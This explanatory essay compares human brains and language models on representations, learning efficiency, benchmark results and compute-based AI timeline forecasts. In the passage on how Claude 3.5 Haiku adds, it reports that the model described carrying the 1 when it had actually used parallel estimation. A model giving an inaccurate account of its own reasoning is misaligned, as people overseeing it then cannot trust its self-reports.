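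Neuroscientists can compare a language model with a brain by testing how well the model's activity predicts the brain's. Volunteers read sentences in a scanner that measures blood flow, a rough sign of neural activity. The researchers feed the same sentences to the model and record the activity of one of its layers as a list of numbers. For each small region of the brain, they find the weighted sum of these numbers that best matches the region's responses to most of the sentences. They then check how well this weighted sum predicts the region's responses to the remaining sentences.

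Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models in this way in *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021). The best, a version of GPT-2, predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in two of the three sets of brain recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, as one would expect if models become more brain-like as they improve.

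Brain recordings are very noisy, so "explainable" variation means the most a model could be expected to predict. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated this limit from how well some people's responses predicted another person's. In their main scanner data, the limit was a correlation of only 0.32, or about a tenth of the total variation.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings and found a more serious problem. The earlier study had chosen its test sentences at random, so many came from the same passages as the sentences used for fitting. Scans taken close together in time look alike, and a trivial formula that used only this fact predicted brain activity better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues held back whole passages for testing instead, most of what the models could still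 predict in the main scanner data came from sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words. Any good description of a text would include these, whether or not it resembled the brain's.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a stricter test. If better models and brains approach the same representation of the world, whatever makes models more alike should also make them better at predicting brain activity. In vision, this was true only up to a point. As early image-recognition networks became more accurate, they became better at predicting activity in the part of a monkey's cortex that recognises objects. But in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that newer networks, some of which rival people at recognising objects, had become worse at predicting this activity as their accuracy increased. This is some of the clearest evidence that engineers can improve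 a system by moving away from the brain's design.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a deeper reality. If the hypothesis is right, brains might be converging on the same model.

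Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision network processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, the researchers found the ten others that the vision network represented most similarly, then counted how many of their captions were also among the ten that the language model represented most similarly. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely. But the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so typically fewer than two of the ten matched. Chance would give about 0.01.

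Researchers have since questioned whether such scores reveal much convergence. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared them with the scores that models get when the inputs are paired at random. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models can seem more alike for purely statistical reasons when they are larger or have more layers to compare. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Larger models were still more alike in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

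In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is quite coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a spaniel might be other animals. Among millions, they would be other spaniels in similar poses, and the models would have to agree about much finer details. When the researchers used more pictures, the agreement collapsed unless they counted proportionally more neighbours. Neither better language models nor more detailed captions solved the problem.

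Vision and language models seem to learn similar broad categories, but the evidence for a single ideal representation is weak. Even if these models shared one, it would not follow that brains use it too, since nearly all the models learn by similar methods from similar data.

### A workspace inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a resemblance to the brain in how the company's Claude models organise their thinking. They started from global workspace theory, which describes how people become aware of information. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel and without awareness. Only a little information at a time enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can talk about this information, hold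 it in mind and reason with it.

To find something similar in a model, the researchers looked for internal activity that makes it more likely to use a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in its activity *h*ℓ would affect the activity *h*final in the last layer, then averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final / ∂*h*ℓ

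The last layer determines which word comes next, so *J*ℓ can translate the activity in an earlier layer into a list of words the model is ready to use. Averaging picks out activity that leads to a word in many contexts rather than just one.

This kind of activity accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, but the model relies on it for reasoning. When researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French and named the franc, not the peseta, as the country's old currency. But it could still continue the passage in Spanish. In another experiment, they removed the most active of these representations. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions that required it to work out one unstated fact before finding another. It did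 much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, probably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

The researchers also fed the model mixtures of two countries' names. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other. Workspace theorists have observed a similar switch in the brain and call it ignition.

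Nobody designed the model to have this structure. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports similar signs of a workspace in two models that use the same layers repeatedly, so the workspace does not depend on one particular design.

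Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processes, as the theory says of the brain, and that they don't know whether the sharp switch is the same as ignition. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop between areas, while information in a standard transformer passes through the layers only once for each token. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

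Memory also differs, since human working memory fades within seconds, while a transformer can look up its activity at any earlier word in the text. The workspaces therefore resemble each other mainly in what they do rather than how they work. A small shared store may be useful to almost any system that reasons, but two systems that have one can still need very different amounts of computation.

### How a model adds, and which mistakes it makes

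A model can also get the same answer as a person by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Schoolchildren learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model instead follows two paths at the same time. One estimates the total, and the other uses only the last digits to work out that the total ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1.

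The model had learned from people's writing how they explain addition, but had developed a different method during training. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for what they do without realising it. The model's method partly resembles human arithmetic, since people also have a rough sense of quantity and memorise the sums of single digits. The main difference from the school method is that the model estimates and calculates in parallel instead of working through the digits in order.

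Mistakes are often more revealing than correct answers, because two good systems will agree on most questions whatever their methods. Suppose two observers each identify 90% of a set of pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. Researchers therefore measure how much two observers agree beyond this:

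κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 0.5 if the observers' results match on 91% of the pictures, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same pictures.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure in *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021) to compare 52 networks with 90 people, who made about 85,000 judgements of distorted or unusual pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes. The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the tests, but they made different mistakes from people. Most networks agreed with each other about which pictures were hard, even when they had learned by quite different methods. In many cases, networks that trained on 10 to 1,000 times as many pictures made more human-like mistakes, which suggests that the data matters at least as much as the design.

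Language models sometimes make the same mistakes as people. Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that the models, like people, are more likely to accept a faulty argument if its conclusion is believable. One such argument is "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." This bias could be a side effect of any efficient way of reasoning with limited time, but the models also learned from an enormous amount of text written by people who share it.

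### Separating the data from the design

The main difficulty with nearly all comparisons between people and language models is that the models are trained to predict what people write. A model should therefore become more human-like as it improves, even if human thinking is far from optimal. If everyone calculated in Roman numerals, a good language model would learn Roman numerals, but that would not show they were the best way to do arithmetic.

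The same problem affects the Platonic representation hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version, in which models converge on whatever structure produced the data they observe. For text, that structure includes human minds, and even photographs mostly show what people thought was worth photographing.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's workspace may consist mainly of words because the model reads and writes words. Human thought also includes images and planned movements. They predict that models able to produce images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If so, the workspace's contents depend on the model's inputs and outputs, although a shared store could still be useful to any mind.

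AlphaGo Zero offers a partial test, because it learned Go without any human games. It rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that people had developed over centuries, which suggests that they are good moves and not just human habits. But it later came to prefer its own variations. It also learned surprisingly late about "ladders", a simple pattern of capture that human beginners are taught in their first lessons.

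A better experiment would vary the training data and the network design independently. Researchers would choose several very different kinds of network. They would train some copies of each kind on human text, pictures and videos, and others only on data that no person had written or selected, such as what a simulated animal senses as it explores a realistic world. All the networks would then do the same tasks, such as finding hidden objects or planning a route. Among networks that performed equally well, the researchers would compare how well each one predicted the brain activity of people or animals doing those tasks, and how often it made the same mistakes.

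If human data causes the resemblance, networks trained on it should be more human-like than equally skilled networks trained without it. If there is one best design, all the networks should become more brain-like as they improve, whatever their training data and starting point. The experiment could cover only abilities that don't require language, because nobody knows how to teach a network a human language without human data.

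Even if all the networks became more brain-like, the brain's design might be the best only for a system with a brain's limitations. The researchers could check this by penalising some of the networks, but not others, for using energy and long connections. If only the penalised networks came to resemble brains, the brain's design would be good for an animal but not necessarily for a data centre.

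## How much experience humans and machines need to learn

People learn to talk, read and do a job from a tiny fraction of the text a language model trains on. This difference in sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is the strongest current evidence that the brain has something machines lack.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, assumes that a child encounters up to about 100 million words by age 13. That estimate is on the high side. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, cites recordings in which children under four heard a few million words a year from adults, a rate that would add up to only tens of millions by age 12.

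The same essay lists 36 trillion tokens of training data for Qwen 3, an open model that Alibaba released in 2025. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child encounters. DeepSeek-V3, another open model, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 110,000 times as many words as the child encounters. In 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* put the difference at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times, so the gap seems to have grown.

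### What a model learns from a child's amount of text

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest full results. In the main track, models could train on at most 100 million words, going over them about ten times. The organisers supplied a training collection that included 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles.

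The models did best at grammar. One test presents pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. After their first competition, the organisers had similarly concluded that models can learn robust rules of language from as many words as a human learner encounters, though not yet by mechanisms that would be plausible in a child (Wilcox, 2025).

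The models learned much less about the world. On a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing scores 50%, most entries scored only a few points higher. Every entry scored below people on a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a separate study that won an award at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving irrelevant information.

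The small models also could not reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt, which large models do easily. Earlier research found that the internal mechanism for this develops only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, far more than a child hears.

No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the overall score of the previous year's winner, which the organisers used as a baseline. Many teams tried presenting the text from easiest to hardest, as a school would, but changing the network or what it had to predict worked better.

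Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best grammar scores in these languages as of 6 May: 80.75% for English (by a model in the main track), 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, describe an entry that ranked first in the multilingual track when submitted, 11 points above their baseline. They used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The technique is useful, but a model trained on such text benefits indirectly from the trillions of words used to train the larger model, so it can't show that a child's exposure to language is enough.

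### Computation in a childhood and in a training run

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its language model Grok 4, about 500 times as much. The ratio would be about 50,000 at the low end of Carlsmith's range and about 5 at the high end.

The difference in computation is probably much smaller than the difference in data, because on the central estimate a brain does hundreds of times more computation than a model for each word it learns from. Most of the brain's computation, though, goes into seeing, moving and other activities.

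In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes makes another comparison, between the cost of training a mind and the cost of using it:

training-to-running ratio = computation used in training ÷ computation used to run one trained copy for a year

A 20-year-old engineer's brain has computed about 20 times as much since birth as it computes in a year of work. This ratio doesn't depend on any estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, because the same brain does the learning and the work.

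According to a figure Byrnes cites from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a company that had just spent a year training an AI model could use the same computers to run "several hundred million" copies of it for the next year. The two ratios differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Karnofsky's figure is an extrapolation to future systems, which Byrnes thinks is based on the trend in language models. Current models probably have a lower ratio. A model that runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, as Mistral Large 4 does when it produces 100 tokens a second, uses about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year. If its training had used as much computation as Grok 4's, its ratio would be about 1.6 million, which is still 80,000 times the engineer's.

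Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference. He mentions a proposal, from Carl Shulman among others, that a network as large as the brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but people die long before then. Byrnes suspects this is only a small part of the explanation. People's skills often level off after some years of practice, which would be odd if their brains had barely begun to learn.

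### Experience that the comparison leaves out

Evolution prepared the brain for learning over hundreds of millions of years, while a language model starts with random parameters. The LessWrong essay argues that much of what looks like fast learning in people comes from assumptions they already have.

In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues gave people a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and collects a key. Players normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognize a ladder or a spike by its appearance, the time rose to more than 20 minutes. A reinforcement-learning program, tested on a smaller version of the game, did about as well without most of these clues as with them, because it had never used them.

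But these players had learned about ladders and keys during their lives, so the experiment does not separate the effects of evolution from those of childhood learning. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel gives two reasons to doubt that evolution explains most of the gap. One is his earlier point that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. The other is that models still need a great deal of data after their initial training. AI developers pay hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, whereas a person who can already program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A model may also attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times.

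The LessWrong essay points out that trained models can also learn quickly. A large model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or follow the conventions of a new program after reading its code. But this learning does not change the model's parameters, so the model loses it when the session ends. Patel's examples are about lasting skills, which current models acquire much more slowly.

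Children also take in far more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain more than 50 times as much data as a large language model's training text contains. The LessWrong essay corrects several of his assumptions. Each retina has about a million output fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% because both eyes see mostly the same things. Over the 200 million waking seconds up to the age of 12, the eyes send 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training text of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits once compressed. The child therefore receives about 15 times as much data as the model, whereas counting words alone gives the child hundreds of thousands of times less.

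This would remove the gap if all those bits were useful for learning to think. Byrnes doubts this, because people who are blind from birth, and even people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. He believes that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, though he did not check the figure. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens he estimates a typical person takes in by adulthood.

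This is a strong answer to the claim that children learn from sheer quantity of sensation. It does not show that words alone would be enough, since a deafblind child can still touch things, move around and feel what follows from an action. A language model learns most of what it knows by reading about such things.

Instead of counting data, Byrnes proposes the fairer test of whether a program could learn to drive in 30 hours with little instruction after spending the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading books and exploring virtual worlds. He argues that if anyone knew a general algorithm that could do this, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

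The LessWrong essayist agrees that some ideas are missing but thinks size is also an obstacle. The computer in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, whereas a brain has thousands of times as many synapses. The essayist gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though nobody has tried it.

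### Trading data for computation

Developers have had little reason to use less data while they could easily collect more. With more computation, they can get more out of the same text. A model trained four times on the same text does almost as well as one trained once on four times as much text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to write new documents related to those in a fixed collection, then added its output to the training data. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have.

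Larger networks also need fewer examples. According to a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, a model's prediction error is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the error that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

Patel uses this formula to argue that size cannot explain the brain's advantage. When developers divide their computation between parameters and data in the most efficient way, the parameter term is about 0.8 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.8 times its former size without increasing the total error. Since 1.8^(1/0.28) is about 8.2, this network would still need more than a tenth of the original data, while people seem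 to need thousands of times less than the original amount. The formula describes current networks and may not hold for a different kind of learner. Patel thinks people are such a learner, with a different curve relating data to error.

Game-playing programs have made larger gains by learning to predict what happens next and then practising in their own simulations. EfficientZero V2 beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It did extremely badly at some of the others, especially those that require long exploration before any reward. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

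Byrnes objects that simulated practice should count as experience when we compare machines with people. A person who replays yesterday's events in her mind isn't paying attention to the world, so mental practice uses up part of her limited lifetime. But a computer can play millions of simulated games between two real ones.

Machines might be able to learn from as little data as people do if they used more computation. But the brain needs less data than machines and, on Carlsmith's central estimate, less computation too. Using more computation would narrow the gap in data but widen the gap in computation, unless better algorithms also reduced the computation needed. If the brain's true figure is near the top of Carlsmith's range, its advantage in computation almost disappears, and it may need less data only because it uses more computation on each piece of data.

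### One education for millions of copies

A company can spread the cost of training a model over all its copies. If training takes 500 times as much computation as a human upbringing and the company runs a million copies, each copy's share is a two-thousandth of the computation in one upbringing. Patel accepts that a company can therefore make money even if training is "ludicrously inefficient".

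A large model also learns far more than one person, as Hinton points out, so it might be fairer to compare its training with the education of hundreds of specialists. This breadth explains part of the difference in data, but not why a model needs so many examples of one narrow skill, such as formatting a Word document. Training a model once and using many copies also helps little when a job depends on facts known only at one workplace, or on conditions that change before developers can collect enough examples.

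### Learning unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns something new. The benchmark consists of short puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and most take people a few minutes.

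For each level, the score is

(actions a person needed ÷ actions the system needed)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The foundation allows a little extra credit for beating the person on a level, but caps the total at 100%.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
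| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at release | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's memory management | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends the model's moves back. ARC Prize uses Astra's score of 62.7% for comparison with other models. If Astra was equally efficient on every level, it needed about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also have got that score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

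The higher score suggests that much of Astra's difficulty in the standard test came from lacking a good way to keep track of earlier moves. Harnesses can greatly change a model's score. In the foundation's own early tests, a harness built by researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's memory management evidently helped across the benchmark, but the resulting score reflects both the model and that software.

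The human baseline is also more demanding than an average person's performance. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the middle result among those who completed it, so people who failed don't count. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that everyone did.

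The score counts only actions in the game. A model loses no points for reasoning for thousands of tokens before each move, or for anything it read during training. The score therefore measures how much a trained system learns from each new observation, but not how much experience or computation it needed to gain that ability. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model may need as few actions as a person without forming the same ideas about the game.

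Astra's result weakens the claim that language models cannot learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. It fits the LessWrong essay's argument that a learner with enough preparation needs few new examples. But these games are short and have exact rules, so the test does not show whether a model could learn a trade over several months and remember it.

### Attempts to close the gap

Investors have begun to fund laboratories that want to replace current training methods. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that one of them, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million. The company estimates that people need between 100,000 and a million times less data to learn than current models do. It wants to find new ways to measure a network's errors during training, and possibly to replace gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI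 researcher, founded the other laboratory, Core Automation, which also wants to build models that need much less data.

Flapping Airplanes regards the brain as a lower bound on what machines can achieve. On this view, the brain proves that a system can learn from little data, but evolution had no reason to find the best way to do it. Machines can also do things brains can't, such as run many simulations quickly or combine what thousands of copies have learned. The Atari results suggest that a machine can sometimes learn from less real experience than a person needs, at least in a small world with simple rules. Nobody has yet shown this for language or for most human work.

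## What to expect of resource use

### Moravec's date

In 1988, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, and past trends in computing power suggested that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010. He therefore expected strong AI, a machine with general human intelligence, at about the same time. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky dates the hardware to 2008 and credits Moravec with almost the right year. But Japan's Earth Simulator was already performing about 36 trillion operations per second by 2002, and strong AI did not arrive with it.

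Moravec's mistake was to assume that once the hardware was fast enough, programmers would soon know what to run on it. A wrong estimate of the brain's speed would not explain the failure of his prediction, because if computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years. Moravec raised his own estimate tenfold in his 1998 book.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. That year, the $1,600 RTX 4090 gaming card reached about 1/250 of that speed in ordinary arithmetic.

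### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec considered only the computation a finished mind uses. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation developers would need to train one with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford it. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Epoch AI explains as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

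She did not know which biological quantity was the right guide, so she used six and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's running compute | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's running compute and the size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
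| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain's running compute | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain's running compute | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra started with the 10²⁴ FLOP a brain performs in about 30 years. She multiplied this by 1,000 because engineers' methods seemed much less efficient than a child's brain. GPT-3, for example, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. She calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

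The last factor of ten came from an argument about markets. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million. If a somewhat larger training run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷.

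For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which she estimated performs 10,000 FLOP/s. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, they performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, and animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could probably use less computation than this. AlphaStar's training used less than evolution performed in a second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

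#### How long a lesson takes

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They come from a formula that we can write as

training compute = *F* × *H* × *N*

*F* is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set this at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain. *N* is the number of lessons the model needs, which increases with its parameter count. She expected the model to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

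*H* is what Cotra calls the effective horizon: how much experience a model needs during training to show whether a change has made it better or worse. A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a plan for a research project might take months to evaluate. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The median horizon is about 30 seconds for the short anchor, nine hours for the medium anchor and one year for the long anchor.

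In the medium case, nine hours is about 3 × 10⁴ seconds, so the median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ lessons. Cotra gave this case the most weight because she thought developers could find ways to shorten very long lessons, for example by splitting a long task into parts or rewarding signs of early progress.

The genome anchor assumes lessons of a year or more but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model that small. By the anchor's reasoning, training a program to learn new video games as well as a person does should have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had done it.

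#### From computation to a date

Cotra then estimated when these amounts would become affordable. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

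A simplified calculation for the medium anchor shows how these assumptions lead to a date. AlphaStar's cost suggests that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷. That is 1.5 million times one per cent of US output, which was about $200 billion. For this anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two years until they had cut it 1,000-fold, which would take until 2040. By then computation would also be about 250 times cheaper, leaving the model six times too expensive. Closing that gap would take another six years or so, making the model affordable around 2046, or a little earlier if the economy grew.

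Cotra did this for all the anchors and combined the results. She put the probability of an affordable transformative model at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050. These estimates depended heavily on her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her best guess of 18% by 2036 with her estimates of 2% under cautious assumptions and 45% under aggressive ones.

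### Can biology date the result?

Yudkowsky replied in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that no such calculation could work. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power, but they can't measure the knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power a mind would take at each level of it. The brain gives only one data point on that requirement, for a process that works nothing like engineering.

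He illustrates this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects machine intelligence to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thinks they will use computation just as differently, and that the comparison seems more reasonable for computation only because people know less about how minds use it.

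He also objected to treating better algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation required. If they only halve it every two or three years, developers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to reach a professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. But in 2006 researchers were just beginning to train networks with several layers, and he doubted that a modest increase in computation would have been enough. The later experiments in which the transformer's advantage grew with scale give this objection some support.

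Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended a more limited use of the method. Suppose developers could build a transformative model by brute force, by training an enormous network with known methods. Once somebody can afford to do that, somebody will either do it or have already found a cheaper way, so the calculation gives a rough latest date. Karnofsky could accept Yudkowsky's point that knowledge keeps improving, because it is a reason to expect success before that date.

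Karnofsky also answered the comparison with energy. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more power, and had begun to match insects when they used about as much as an insect does. He thought AI progress had roughly followed this pattern for computation but not for power.

The bound holds only if brute force works. Yudkowsky suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Cotra allowed for this kind of failure in the last row of her table. She also treated her median as a rough central estimate rather than a latest date, because she thought missing data, regulation and other obstacles might cancel out the effect of more efficient methods. Yudkowsky's criticism therefore applies more strongly to her use of the number than to Karnofsky's.

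### How the forecast has fared

In 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened since. He measured progress in *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers' algorithms use it. Cotra had forecast that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, as had the researcher Tom Davidson in a 2023 update. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because each year training runs used 3.6 times as much computation and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

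Algorithms account for most of the error. The forecasts had expected algorithms to improve by only 30% a year, which implies that they expected computation to grow about 2.8-fold a year. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.3 a year on computation and 2.3 a year on algorithms, or a combined factor of about 230 over five years. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

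The record supports Cotra and Karnofsky on one important point. More computation kept producing better models, and developers did not need the new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky also seems to have been wrong to suspect that GPT-style models would soon stop improving, although developers have added to GPT-3's training method, for example by rewarding models for correct reasoning.

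The record supports Yudkowsky on the date. Cotra's forecast was wrong about how fast people learn to build AI, which he had said nobody could extrapolate. She had admitted spending less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Yudkowsky also expected the AI she was forecasting to arrive well before 2050, which Alexander now thinks is likely.

Neither side can claim that the record has tested the anchors. Alexander found that using only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. One reason is that when growth is rapid, even large errors shift the forecast date relatively little. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, which growth of 10.7-fold a year covers in less than 13 years. That much uncertainty is tolerable for someone who only wants a date, but not for someone planning how many chips to buy.

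We can still roughly check the lowest anchor. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, developers using Cotra's 2020 methods would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP to match it. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median and a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's. Grok 4 did not transform the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, so the lifetime anchor looks somewhat too low, as Cotra suspected.

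Alexander thinks the evidence also rules out the short horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people hours and have not yet matched people in general. But the length of a task a trained model can finish is different from the length of the lessons it needed. Language models learned much of what they know by predicting one word at a time, and some can now write software for hours. The evidence could equally mean that short lessons teach more than Cotra expected.

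### What each view implies

The four views about human cognition lead to different uses of the brain's figures. In this table, "estimate" means roughly what a machine will need, "ceiling" means more than the best possible machine will need, and "floor" means less than a machine will need.

| Resource | The brain is close to the best | Far better algorithms exist | Copying the brain is easiest | General methods need no human model |
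|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running compute | Estimate: about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Ceiling | Estimate for a brain-like design, floor for an emulation | No guide |
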